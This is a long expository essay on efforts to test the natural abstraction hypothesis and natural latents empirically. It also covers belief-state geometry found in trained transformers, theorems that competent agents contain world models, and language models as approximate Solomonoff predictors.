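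It makes more sense to compare the error with the amount of information the parts share. If the temperature could be anywhere within a hundred degrees, two cubic millimetres of air share more than twenty bits, so losing half a bit hardly matters. If the parts share only the answer to a yes-or-no question, they share at most one bit, and the same loss is at least half of it. Some variables clearly fail by this standard. When ρ is 0.3, the parts share only 0.07 bits, and a latent that explains all of it has a redundancy error of 0.19 bits per part. A claim that a latent is approximately natural can therefore be refuted, provided that someone sets the permitted ratio of error to shared information before making the measurement.

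### Who chooses the parts

The freedom to choose how a system is divided into parts is harder to control. Dividing the same system differently can change its natural latent. In the exact version of the shared-bit example, suppose one part contains both copies of S and the other contains both private tosses. S still mediates between the parts, but the private tosses reveal nothing about S, so redundancy fails by one full bit. The parts are now independent, and their natural latent is empty.

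The size of the parts matters as well. A chunk of ten gas molecules would leave the temperature uncertain by tens of degrees. In the die example, Wentworth and Lorell prefer two groups of 500 rolls to a thousand separate parts, because their error bounds get worse as the number of parts grows. This is sensible, but it means the tester can improve a variable's score by redrawing the boundaries between parts.

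A trivial variable can also easily pass if we choose the right division. If the parts are the fortieth word in each of two copies of a novel, that word is an exact natural latent. If the parts are the two whole copies, the natural latent is the entire text. The plot can be recovered from either copy but doesn't mediate, because the copies share far more than the plot. Nearly anything that exists in duplicate is a natural latent over some pair of parts, so the claim that important variables are natural latents over *some* division is almost impossible to refute and has little value.

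The theorem applies only if both agents divide the data in the same way, which suggests a remedy. A division that only the theorist would think of can't support a translation between a person and a machine, so researchers could insist on divisions that ignore the variable under test, such as equal cubes of space or the first and second halves of a document. A variable that passed only under divisions chosen by its advocates would count as a failure. Researchers could also compare a system's state now with its state much later, a case the paper covers. If part of the state almost never changes and the rest is thoroughly scrambled, the unchanging part should be a natural latent.

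### Whether minds represent them

Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that minds will tend to use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, so a system that must predict one part from the other through a narrow channel benefits from sending only that variable. It is also the largest redundant variable, so a system that can't rely on any single input benefits from tracking it. Neither argument is a theorem about learning, and a network with plenty of spare capacity could carry much more information than the minimum.

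To test the claim about minds, researchers would start with a variable that already met the conditions over a fixed division into two parts. They would train networks of several designs until each predicted both parts about as well as possible, then train a small model, called a probe, to recover the variable from the networks' internal activity. If the probe couldn't recover the variable from some networks that predicted as well as the others, that would count against the claim.

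A weak probe may miss a variable that the network represents, while a powerful one could compute the variable from any faithful record of X₁, so its success would show only that the network had kept its input. Researchers would need to run the same probe on the raw data and on an untrained network, and check that it does clearly worse on both. They could also alter the represented value and see whether the network's predictions change to match.

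The concepts that matter most for alignment may be the least likely to pass the test. A reader of *The Plan* argues that love, humour and probably consciousness are natural concepts for humans because of how human minds work, and may not be natural for an AI with a different architecture. If capable networks turned out to lack these concepts, a defender could reply that the concepts were never natural latents. That would save the claim about minds by giving up part of the claim about the environment. Researchers can prevent this by testing whether a concept satisfies the conditions for a natural latent before they look for it in a network.

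The *Introduction* to a 2026 series on natural latents in Gaussian systems makes a more specific prediction. When observers share many features of a scene, some more strongly correlated than others, the best shared latent keeps the strong features and drops the weak ones entirely. As the observers move apart and the correlations decay, their shared concept should therefore lose features one at a time instead of gradually blurring. The *Introduction* suggests that researchers could look for this in trained networks, though a gradual blur might mean only that real data aren't Gaussian. It also says that the larger hope, that theorems about abstraction would lead to predictions and then to experiments, "mostly hasn't happened yet".

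## Attempts to test natural latents

Wentworth set out to test his theory of abstraction in April 2021, more than two years before he and Lorell had a definition of natural latents. He regarded the natural abstraction hypothesis as mainly an empirical claim, and the Long-Term Future Fund gave him a grant to work on it for at least six months. He had no way to compute the abstractions in a given system, so he hoped to build an algorithm that would detect them as a thermometer measures temperature, then apply it to the real world and check whether it returned things people have words for.

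### The 2021 project

*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth's account of the project's first six months, splits the hypothesis into three claims and pairs each with an experiment. The first claim is that the physical world has small summaries, which he would test by running a detailed simulation and counting how many numbers capture all the information one region carries about a distant one. The second is that people use those summaries, which he would test by checking whether the numbers correspond to anything a person would recognise. The third is that other minds use them too, which he would test by training networks in a simulated world whose abstractions he already knew and looking for the same abstractions inside them.

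All three experiments depend on a calculation that is usually far too large to carry out. If a chair consists of 100 patches of wood and each patch has ten possible states, a complete table of probabilities for the chair has 10¹⁰⁰ entries.

Linear systems avoid this problem, because a modest table of covariances captures all the information one Gaussian region carries about another. For *Computing Natural Abstractions*, Wentworth generated a random network of 50,000 Gaussian variables, picked two neighbourhoods far apart, and counted the dimensions they shared. Neighbourhoods of 110 variables shared only about three to ten, depending on how he counted. This was a weak test, because long chains of random linear steps tend to leave few shared dimensions anyway. For example, if a signal keeps 90 per cent of its strength at each step in one direction and 80 per cent in another, after 50 steps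 it is about 360 times as strong in the first direction as in the second. The experiment also couldn't test whether the summaries match human concepts, since people have no concepts for parts of a random network.

Wentworth planned to extend the method to more complicated systems by treating them as roughly linear within small regions. The plan failed because many real systems are chaotic. A chaotic system travels far before returning close to an earlier state, so nobody can tell from a small region which information the chaos will destroy. Wentworth had also suggested a test, which was to simulate some objects, calculate how their final positions depend on their initial ones, and see whether the strongest patterns correspond to whole objects. A reader who tried this with hundreds of particles over more than 1,000 steps ran into a similar difficulty, because the calculated sensitivities exploded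 even though the arrangement looked stable.

Wentworth put on hold his hopes for a fast cycle of engineering, experiment and theory, and went back to what he called "glacially slow theorizing". The failure was at least informative, because he could identify the wrong assumption.

Thinking about chaos also led him to the Telephone Theorem, which he named after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. Information about the original message can't increase from one player to the next, and it can't fall below zero, so the losses must eventually become negligible. If each player gets a yes-or-no answer wrong one time in a hundred, one repetition preserves 0.92 bits of information about the original answer, but a hundred repetitions preserve only about 0.013 bits. In the long run, the only information that survives is what each stage passes on exactly. For example, an isolated gas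 has the same energy from one moment to the next.

*Natural Abstractions*, a 2023 review of the programme, objects that this describes an infinite limit, whereas people use most concepts over a limited range. For example, the speed of a gear matters to someone a few feet away but not to someone in another galaxy. It also points out that no theorem established that the surviving information fits into a small summary. Wentworth had called that claim "basically proven", but agreed that he had overstated it.

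In 2021 he felt very close to having a program that would take a simulation and return its abstractions. *The Plan 2022 Update* (2022) says that he had hoped to have efficient algorithms by the middle of that year, but that this "basically didn't happen". He thought he had proved that systems take a convenient mathematical form once one accounts for their abstractions, which would have made the calculations easier. He later told the reviewers that the proof was wrong, and gave an 80 per cent chance that the statement itself was false.

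### A small network that drew digits

Wentworth did run some experiments in 2022. He and Jeffery Andrade both tried and failed to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by simple rules. This would have been a good test because people who study the game agree on many of its objects, such as the glider, a small pattern that travels across the grid. Without a published account of the attempts, nobody else can tell whether the definition or the calculation was at fault.

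The other experiment, which Wentworth judged "worked quite well", used a small network that turns a list of numbers into an image of a handwritten digit. Wentworth calculated how much a small change in each number alters each pixel, then used a singular value decomposition to sort the possible changes by how strongly they alter the image. A strong change might tilt a 7 or thicken its stroke, but the network can't produce most conceivable rearrangements of the pixels. He also found inputs that made two separately trained networks produce nearly the same image, and the possible changes to that image were roughly the same in both networks.

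If the natural abstraction hypothesis holds on this small scale, patches of a picture that don't touch should depend strongly on the same few combinations of input numbers. The network's design partly guarantees this. The standard digit images have 784 pixels, but a network with 20 input numbers, for example, can change them in at most 20 independent ways, whatever digits look like. The result would therefore support the hypothesis only if the patches shared far fewer than 20 combinations. Wentworth didn't write up the experiment with figures.

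In the 2022 update, Wentworth also warned about theory running ahead of expectations while practice falls behind them, a warning that critics have since turned against him. Two years later, a reader quoted it and asked how practice had gone since. Wentworth answered that the difficulty had been "pretty on-par" with his expectations. He had privately estimated that the core theory would take about three years and its application another five. The weakness of the warning sign is that it depends on what the researcher expects, so slow practical progress won't warn a researcher who expected it, even if the theory is drifting.

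The reviewers found it worrying that nobody had run a major empirical test almost two years after Wentworth announced a project to do so. On three occasions in 2021, they noted, he had seemed optimistic about running experiments soon. They thought that researchers who simply studied the insides of networks were already learning more about whether networks share concepts. Wentworth replied that he had a lot of evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis, though not all of it was in a form that others could assess. He added that it was hard to know whether an experiment measured the right thing when it tested the details he was still working out.

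This is a fair reason to put off testing the details. But private evidence can't settle a disagreement with anyone else. The time experiments take doesn't explain why there are so few, since Wentworth says that running one and exploring the results takes him a couple of weeks at most.

### The image editor

Wentworth thought the biggest problem with his earlier mathematics was that it handled approximation badly. After natural latents solved this, he and Lorell spent three to four months in late 2023 and early 2024 trying to build an image editor.

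The editor was to use a standard image-generating network. A user would change the values of natural latents inside the network instead of repainting pixels. If one latent represented the position of a person's head, for example, changing it would move the head, and the network would redraw the neck and the shadow to match. Other people had built editors on a similar principle, but Wentworth and Lorell hoped that natural latents would correspond more closely to human concepts, so that users would feel they were directly changing the things in the picture.

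They wanted a product because its users would give steady feedback on the theory. A theorist can easily overlook a case that a mathematical definition of "head" gets wrong, but a user who moves a head and sees the hair stay behind will notice at once. The theorist can then look for the cause.

Wentworth described the project as an attempt to "speedrun" the gap between theory and practice. He thought even a correct theory would normally need many rounds of improvement before it worked in practice. Instead of going through them, he and Lorell tried the easiest and crudest method at every step. They expected this to fail, but thought they would learn something useful from the failure. It did fail, but they learned very little, and both came to regard the project as "a pretty major mistake".

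Wentworth later said that his more recent experiments with image generators had gone about as well as the one with digits, but that he had held them to a much higher standard. With the digits, he had been satisfied to "move any stuff in any natural way at all", and now he wanted to move one person's head. He therefore counted roughly the same degree of success as a good result in 2022 and a bad one in 2024. Both judgements may be reasonable, since a product has to do more than a demonstration. But he doesn't seem to have announced a threshold for success in either experiment, and without one it is hard to say what either result implies about the theory.

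### How a test can fail without informing anyone

The editor could work only if the theory was right, the crude shortcuts preserved the parts of it that mattered, and the program had no serious bugs. A fault in any of these would have produced the same bad edits, so the edits alone could not show which one had failed. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem.

Such a failure reveals little, as some invented figures show. Suppose the theory has a 50 per cent chance of being right. If it is right, the shortcuts have a 20 per cent chance of being good enough and the program a 70 per cent chance of working, so the editor succeeds 14 per cent of the time. If the theory is wrong, the editor always fails. By Bayes's rule, a failure lowers the probability that the theory is right from 50 per cent to 46. If careful methods had a 90 per cent chance of being good enough and the program a 95 per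 cent chance of working, a failure would lower it to 13 per cent. Wentworth and Lorell in effect chose the uninformative version of the test by using methods they expected to fail.

A success would also have been hard to interpret. Other editors could already make some natural-looking changes, so Wentworth and Lorell would have had to show that natural latents did better than the variables those editors used.

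They could have located the fault by testing the parts separately. For example, they could have started with artificial pictures whose two halves share a colour and nothing else, so that the colour is a natural latent by construction. If the program had missed the colour, they would have known the fault was in the shortcuts or the code. Next, they could have measured how well the variables it found in a real image generator satisfied mediation and redundancy. They would have needed users only after that, to compare edits based on natural latents with edits based on other variables without knowing which were which. The physicists in Chicago worked similarly, measuring small piles before they built a large one.

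Wentworth learned more from his earlier test on *E. coli* than from the editor, because the equations were well established, so he could attribute the failure to the definition of an agent.

### Fluids and the 2025 plan

In 2024 Wentworth and Lorell also spent several weeks applying natural latents to fluid mechanics, but had no notable result by the end of the year. They again had a product in mind, a better fluid simulator. Programs that simulate fluids divide them into cells. Halving the width of the cells in three dimensions produces eight times as many and usually requires twice as many time steps, so the computer does sixteen times the work. Engineers therefore use large cells where they can, and have to work out for themselves which averages of the finer motion to keep. Wentworth thought that if natural latents could identify the right averages automatically, the resulting simulator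 could make all existing ones obsolete.

Fluids are a better test than pictures of people, because physicists already know the equations and anyone can score a simulator by its accuracy for a given amount of computing, without relying on users' opinions. They also allow an easy first test. Density, velocity and temperature summarise an ordinary flow well, so the method should find them without help. Turbulence would be a much harder test, because nobody has such a good summary of it. Physicists have worked on turbulence for more than a century, so the lack of a result after a few weeks is weak evidence against the theory.

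The 2025 version of *The Plan* describes two ways to make progress, one of which starts from physical systems and looks for properties, such as the chaos in a gas, that make a particular summary the best one for any observer. Useful feedback on the theory would have to come from systems Wentworth hadn't considered when he chose its definitions. The gas can't test the theory, because he has used it as a standard example for years and would have changed any definition that didn't fit it.

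The other approach starts from minds. Researchers would train networks with different designs on different data from the physical world, preferably images or video, and look for patterns that all of them represent in similar ways. Ideally they would learn how networks store such patterns before knowing what the patterns are, so that they could then use trained networks to discover abstractions. Wentworth thinks that SLT, or something like it, is probably necessary for this, but that it doesn't explain how the structure of the world comes to be represented in a network, which is the central question. He calls this side of the work "wide open".

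By then his main focus had moved from natural latents to finding whatever comes next. The definition leaves a lot out, including how minds encode a latent and which laws relate one latent to another. But if theorists build more theory on natural latents before anyone has measured them, a later failure will be as hard to trace as the image editor's.

### Measurements inside trained networks

Nobody appears to have published a direct measurement of both mediation and redundancy in a trained network, perhaps partly because very few people work on the subject. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in the Shallow Review survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers work on it, and lists mostly theoretical work.

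The conditions are also hard to measure. Wentworth and Lorell define them for any number of parts, but a test could start with two patches of a picture. Researchers can establish redundancy by predicting the latent accurately from each patch alone. Mediation is harder to establish because they have to show that the patches share no further information once the latent is fixed, and a widely used type of neural estimator gives only a lower bound on shared information. An estimate close to zero could mean that the latent mediates or that the estimator missed a subtle connection.

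Researchers would have to choose the variables as well. The reviewers' example is a pair of particles whose positions are correlated. The two positions share information, but the centre of mass and the distance between the particles may share none. Wentworth replied that physical causes act locally, which favours variables describing small regions of space. The reviewers doubted that this would always pick out one choice, since physicists consider the centre of mass a reasonable variable.

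*Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* proposes a calculation that could make natural latents easier to find. Instead of checking the two conditions directly, a program would look for a latent that shares as much information as possible with each part while containing as little as possible overall. In the example of a shared coin toss and two private ones, including the shared toss adds one bit of content to the latent and two bits to the total shared information, one for each part. Including a private toss also adds one bit of content, but only one bit of shared information. If each bit of content carries a penalty between 1 and 2, the program will keep the shared toss and discard the private ones. Someone would still have to measure how well the result satisfied the original conditions.

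Researchers with other aims have measured something that resembles redundancy. *Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior* (2022) looks at agents trained in simulated tasks, including one with road traffic. For a fact S, such as whether another car is near the junction, it splits the network's representation Z into halves Z₁ and Z₂ and estimates

R = I(S; Z₁) + I(S; Z₂) − I(S; Z).

R was positive in every case, which suggests that the halves overlap in what they reveal about S. Natural latents require more than overlap, and R can be positive even when neither half determines S. For example, if S is a yes-or-no fact that contains 0.69 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits), each half reveals 0.5 nats, and together they reveal everything, then R is 0.31. The information estimates are also lower bounds, so R will be too high if the estimator misses more of the information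 in Z than in the halves.

*Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues) found that a random subset of a layer's neurons closely resembles the whole layer, provided the subset is large enough. This too is redundancy inside the network, whereas a natural latent has to be redundant across parts of the world. For example, a network could store ten copies of a fact that can be inferred from only one corner of a picture. Neither result measures mediation.

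### Convergence between networks

The best-known evidence for natural abstraction is indirect. Separately trained networks often develop similar representations, as the hypothesis implies. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues proposed that such universality is widespread, after finding detectors for edges and curves in several vision networks, though they described their evidence as anecdotal.

In 2024 Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that large networks trained on different data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Researchers can't match such networks neuron by neuron, so Huh and colleagues compared how each one arranges the same items. If a vision model places a picture of a beach close to pictures of a harbour and a lake, they would check whether a language model places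 the beach's caption close to the other two captions. Better language models agreed more closely with vision models. But the highest score was about 0.16, where 1 means every item has the same neighbours in both models, so roughly five out of six neighbours differed. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap was noise or a real disagreement.

A critic of these hypotheses argued in February 2026 that the evidence from vision networks is messier than it looks. Researchers notice features they recognise, and may overlook neurons like one that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Edge detectors are also close to the best possible way to encode a small patch of an image, so finding them in different networks is no more surprising than getting the same value of π from different calculators. There is much less evidence that different networks represent dogs or trees in the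 same way.

The amount of compression may also matter. One researcher who joined the discussion had trained the same design on different amounts of text. When the network could memorise the text, it reached 97 per cent accuracy, but nothing it had learned carried over to new material. When there was too much text to memorise, it reached only about 43 per cent, but it sorted passages from unfamiliar novels into coherent groups. This fits Wentworth and Lorell's argument that a system has more reason to use natural latents when it can't store everything, but the researcher didn't report whether the groups satisfied either of the two conditions for a natural latent.

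### Shared data, shared goals and a shared world

Several critics accept that networks converge but doubt that this reveals anything about the world independent of humans. *Reality and Practice*, a 2026 machine learning conference paper, points out that Huh and colleagues' method compares only relations between items, and that the networks are converging on a statistic describing which things occur together in their data. Following the later Wittgenstein, it interprets the shared categories as products of human practice, which changes over time. The critic from February 2026 adds that enlarging the data won't remove the human influence, because satellite images, medical scans and protein structures all come from instruments that people designed to record what interested them. Another group proposed in 2026 that networks and brains resemble each other where they developed under similar ecological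 constraints. They cite systematic differences between species and between individuals, which would be odd if every capable system were approaching the same optimum.

None of this contradicts the translation theorem, which applies only to agents that already make the same predictions about the same data. It covers networks that share concepts because they share data. The arguments do weaken the larger hope that a system with different senses and data would also arrive at human concepts. Both the hypothesis and its rivals imply that today's networks should resemble each other, so finding more such resemblances won't show which is right.

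*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that the hypothesis is hard to refute, because a defender can attribute almost any disagreement between two systems to their senses, surroundings, limits or goals. Its main example is a game on a six-by-six grid of black and white squares. One program scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, so it has a use for the concept "top half". Another scores points for making the rim white and the centre black, so it has a use for "rim". The two programs would probably form different concepts, even though they have the same view of the grid and the same amount of memory.

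In a reply, apparently by Wentworth, a defender of the hypothesis accepts that a lack of convergence among systems with different goals is one of the main things that would falsify it, but adds that the goals must require fairly general abilities and the systems must have them. That makes the claim testable, as long as someone specifies, before looking at the results, how general the abilities must be.

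Each round starts from a random pattern. If the squares are independent, one part of the grid carries no information about another, so the natural latent is empty. Neither "top half" nor "rim" meets the definition of a natural latent, and the theory doesn't imply that the programs will share them. The example is not evidence against natural latents, but it suggests that some useful concepts come from a system's goals rather than from redundancy in the world. The theory would not help find or translate those concepts.

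Human navigators are a real example of the disagreement the grid is meant to illustrate. When traditional navigators in the Caroline Islands of Micronesia sail between two islands, they picture a third and follow its position against the stars. They find the bird's-eye maps of modern sailors very hard to understand, and Western anthropologists had just as much trouble with the third island. Some took it for an emergency refuge, although it is sometimes imaginary. Both groups had the same kind of brain and were dealing with the same sort of sea. When a reader raised the case in 2021, Wentworth answered that goals influence which abstractions a mind picks from a discrete set, but not what is in the set. The anthropologists eventually worked out what the navigators meant, which fits this view. Their success would also fit a continuous range of concepts, and the reviewers found no theorem that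 rules one out.

The convergence experiment from the 2021 plan could distinguish between these explanations, now that natural latents provide the definition it needed. Researchers would build a simulated world in which some variables satisfy mediation and redundancy while others, equally common in the data, fail one of the conditions. They would then train networks with different sensory inputs and goals, where every goal requires general abilities. If the networks converged much more on the natural latents than on the other variables, shared data alone couldn't explain the difference. If they converged equally on both kinds, or only when their sensory inputs and goals matched, the critics would have the better explanation.

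## Predictions about belief states and world models in trained systems

The convergence experiment requires a simulated world whose structure researchers know in advance. The research group Simplex already uses such worlds. It generates training data from a small random process, calculates what an ideal observer would believe after each symbol, and looks for those beliefs inside a network trained only on the data. This work comes close to the testable predictions that Showell requested from agent foundations. Wyeth's forecast about language models and universal prediction also comes close, as does a theorem that competent agents must have learned how their world works.

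### What an ideal observer believes

A hidden Markov model is a machine that moves at random among a few hidden states and emits a symbol at each move. An observer who knows how the machine works but sees only the symbols has to infer its state. The observer's belief state is their probability distribution over the hidden states.

Suppose the machine repeats a cycle of three symbols: a 0, a 1 and a random bit. An observer who starts with no idea of the position and sees 0 and then 1 knows that the random bit comes next. An observer who sees 1 and then 0 can't tell whether the 0 was the random bit or the fixed one, and the two are equally likely. Both observers think the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the first is certain that the symbol after that will be 0, while the second gives a 1 there a probability of ¾. Computational mechanics, a theory of the limits of prediction,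 implies that a perfect predictor must distinguish the two situations, because otherwise it would predict the later symbol less accurately.

The rule for updating a belief η after a symbol *x* is

new η = η*T*ₓ / (sum of the entries of η*T*ₓ),

where the table *T*ₓ gives the probability of emitting *x* while moving from each state to each other state.

With three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. In a process called Mess3, each state tends to persist and mostly emits its own letter (A, B or C). In one version, the process moves to each of the other two states with probability 0.15, then emits the new state's letter with probability 0.6 and each of the other letters with probability 0.2. The observer starts at (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) and moves to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) after an A. A second A leads to about (0.73, 0.13, 0.13), and a B instead leads to about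 (0.32, 0.51, 0.17). Each letter maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy of itself, and repeating the three maps produces a fractal whose shape the theorist cannot adjust once the process is chosen.

### Looking for the shape in a network

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a transformer on sequences from Mess3. They recorded its residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, which here had 64 entries. They knew the ideal belief *b* for every input, so they used linear regression to find a matrix *W* and a constant *c* for which

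*b* ≈ *Wa* + *c*,

where *a* is the list of activations. The fitted points reproduced the fractal.

A regression on 64 variables can overfit, so the team ran controls. When they shuffled the beliefs among the network's inputs, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. A regression fitted on 20 per cent of the inputs still worked on the other 80 per cent. The fractal emerged gradually during training, as the network's predictions improved.

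The Mess3 result can't show that the network tracks beliefs, though, because in Mess3 the probabilities of the next letter determine the belief exactly. A network that had learned only good next-letter probabilities would produce the same result. The other process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which imply the same odds for the next bit. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs with an *R*² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match, but matched distances between next-bit predictions with an *R*² of only 0.31.

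However, the team didn't find the shape in the last layer or any other single layer, only in the combined activations from all the layers. This is consistent with the theory, since a network can discard information it doesn't need to predict the next symbol before it reaches the last layer. But because the theory doesn't specify where the beliefs should be, it is harder to refute than the precision of the fractal suggests.

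A model can predict optimally even if a linear regression cannot read its beliefs. Rick Goldstein chose a transformer's weights by hand so that it predicts the three-bit process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The prediction that trained models would represent beliefs linearly was therefore a guess about what training produces. If it had failed, the theorem about optimal prediction would still hold.

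### An unexpected fractal

The first revision came from *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025). The paper examined a one-layer transformer partway through its computation, just after the attention step gathers information from earlier symbols, and found a fractal whose shape differed from the predicted one.

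Ideal updating is recursive, because each belief depends on the one before, whereas attention works in parallel and adds up separate contributions from the earlier symbols. The team changed the equation to match attention, so that it starts from the belief an observer would have with no data and adds the correction that each symbol would justify if it were the only one seen. In the version of Mess3 above, a correction shrinks by a factor of 1 − 3 × 0.15 = 0.55 with each step into the past. After a long run of As, the sum gives the A state a probability of about 0.93. An ideal observer levels off at about 0.82, because another A adds little information once the state is fairly clear. The rest of the layer then turns the attention step's fractal into the correct one.

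The trained network's attention weights decayed at the rate the new equation implies, and attention moved the activations in the directions it implies. Piotrowski and colleagues worked out the equation after seeing the odd fractal, so its general form was fitted after the fact. But the process that generated the data determines the decay rate, so they could not adjust it to match the network. The team had revised the theory because of a measurement on a trained network, and could then check further quantities that the revised theory implied.

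### Ten dimensions or 242

In 2024 Shai and colleagues thought their finding strongly suggested that a network with the lowest possible loss needs about as many dimensions as the smallest machine that generates its data has states. A later experiment, in *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026), went against this. It ran five small processes in parallel and encoded each combination of their outputs as one of 432 symbols, so nothing in the data showed that there were five processes. Each process has a three-dimensional state space. A network that tracked them jointly would need 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while one that tracked them separately would need two per process, or ten in all. When the processes are independent, both methods predict equally well.

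Eleven dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the trained network's activations, whereas joint tracking would have required 135. Larger networks with enough room for the joint version gave similar results. The team then replaced some symbols with random ones. This made the beliefs about the five processes depend on each other, so tracking each process separately lost information. The networks still settled near ten dimensions first and expanded later, if at all.

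This was a riskier test than the first fractal experiment because two hypotheses from the same framework gave very different numbers. However, in all five processes, as in Mess3, the odds of the next output determine the belief, so the experiment shows how a network arranges predictive information but not that this information goes beyond the next symbol.

### Language models that had never seen the process

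In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), Balcells, Lee and colleagues studied six open language models with up to 9 billion parameters instead of purpose-built networks. They gave each model a prompt of 20,000 letters generated by one of 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of which they designed for the study. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that point, linear regressions recovered the beliefs with peak *R*² values between 0.83 and 0.99.

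For many of these processes, next-letter probabilities don't determine the belief. Balcells and colleagues calculated how much of the belief a regression on the true probabilities alone would miss, then measured how much better a regression on the activations did. In most cases, the two figures had a correlation of 0.85 or more across processes. This is better evidence than a high *R*² alone, because the theory also implies where the advantage should vanish, as it did for Mess3.

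The team also replaced a model's belief with a different one partway through the network. The model's output moved towards what the new belief implied, whereas inserting a random belief did not have this effect.

The evidence is limited in several ways. The team chose processes that the models could predict well. Beliefs could also be recovered surprisingly well from activations on much simpler sequences, so part of the high *R*² reflects how easy the regression is. And the interventions didn't settle whether belief information beyond the next letter affects later predictions. Such an effect would most clearly distinguish the theory from the simpler account that the network tracks only the next letter.

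Nobody knows the hidden process that generates ordinary text, so the theory no longer predicts a specific shape. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for belief-like triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts in large pretrained models. Only one candidate passed both a prediction test and an intervention test. Because the search could succeed by finding any suitable shape, it is a much weaker test of the theory than predicting one particular fractal.

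*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to addressing agency. The researchers trained a transformer on the joint behaviour of two automata, each of which receives the other's output as its input. The network represented beliefs about the two in separate places, and regressions recovered both with an *R*² of at least 0.992. Replacing the belief about one automaton shifted the output about 98 per cent of the way to what the new belief implied, though such steering was harder with some other processes. The researchers call the automata agents, but they have only a memory and rules for responding at random, with no goals. The researchers also proved that any joint process of this kind can be described as two such agents in a loop. Because the description fits every such process, no experiment on one could show it to be wrong, so this experiment tests a theory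 of prediction rather than a theory of agency.

### Whether a competent agent must know its world

Goals are central to the second case. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a theorem that seems to contradict the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation of it.

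Their agent lives in an environment with finitely many states. It can see which state it is in, it can get from any state to any other, and the odds of each outcome never change. Someone gives it a goal made of up to *n* steps to complete in order, such as reaching a state, taking an action there and returning. A goal may also offer a choice between two such sequences. The agent must achieve every goal of this kind with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. If it does, its behaviour alone determines an estimate of the probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to a given result, with an error of at most

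√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

The proof contains a procedure for extracting the estimate. Suppose an action has a 30 per cent chance of opening a door. The researcher sets a goal that requires the agent to try the action 100 times, returning to the same place each time. The agent can succeed in either of two ways: the door opens at most *r* times, or it opens more than *r* times. Its actions show which alternative it is pursuing. When *r* is 10 it should choose "more than", and when *r* is 50 it should choose "at most". A perfect agent switches when *r* reaches 30, the median number of openings, which reveals the probability. An imperfect agent may choose wrongly when the alternatives are nearly even, so its switch gives only a range for the probability.

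With *n* = 101, δ = 0 and *P* = 0.3, the bound is about 0.065. If the agent had only half the best possible success rate, the bound would still be about 0.09. For rare events, the bound can be larger than the probability itself. If *P* is 0.001, the bound is 0.0045, so the agent could treat the event as impossible or as five times as likely as it is. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action can be optimal for its goals without having learned any of these probabilities, and without its behaviour revealing anything about them.

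An experiment applied a simplified version of the procedure to agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents trained on more experience could handle longer goals, and the average error in the extracted model fell roughly as 1/√*n*, the same rate as the bound. Every agent failed completely at some goals of every length tested, so strictly the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them. The experiment instead tested whether the theorem's conclusion holds for agents that are competent only on average, and in this small environment it did.

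The result is hard to use against Brooks because the theorem implies only that someone could reconstruct the odds by asking an agent enough questions, not that the agent stores a model in any recognisable form or plans with one. Asking these questions is close to asking for the odds outright, since an agent that bets correctly at every threshold has in effect stated the frequency. A follower of Brooks could accept this and still deny that the agent contains a representation. The experiment doesn't separate the two views, because any explanation of how the agents learned to choose well among uncertain outcomes implies that their choices reflect the odds.

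The theory has changed, but through argument rather than measurement. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's influential good regulator theorem (1970) supposedly proved that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues point out that it establishes only that the best controller responds to each state in a fixed way, which could mean responding to every state identically. Their own theorem applies only to agents that meet much stronger requirements, but it does show that those agents contain a model. They listed the assumption that the environment is fully visible as a limitation, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partially visible environments.

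### Universal prediction in context

Solomonoff induction is an ideal method of prediction that gives simpler programs more weight, but no computer can carry it out exactly. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues trained networks to approximate it using the output of randomly chosen programs. Wan and Mei (2025) argued in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* that ordinary language models also approximate it. Wyeth had co-written a paper making a similar claim but had seen no convincing evidence for it. *LLM In-Context Learning as Approximating Solomonoff* describes Wyeth's one-week attempt to falsify the idea.

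Wyeth drew 10,000 sequences of 0s and 1s from the random-program generator that Grau-Moya and colleagues had used, and tested how well several sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, predicted each symbol from the ones before it. For comparison, Wyeth trained a transformer specifically for the task, though for only about a tenth as long as Grau-Moya and colleagues had. The other baselines were Markov models, which predict from the last few symbols and were fitted to a separate set of 10,000 sequences.

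All the GPT-2 models did much better than the Markov models and nearly as well as the specially trained network. A poor result would have counted against the theory. But larger GPT-2 models were not consistently better, although one would expect a better language model to approximate Solomonoff's scheme more closely. After seeing this result, Wyeth suggested that larger models may have a stronger bias towards text, and noted that they seemed slightly better on long sequences. Wyeth was unsure whether language models approximate Solomonoff's scheme or "do something else" that happens to work.

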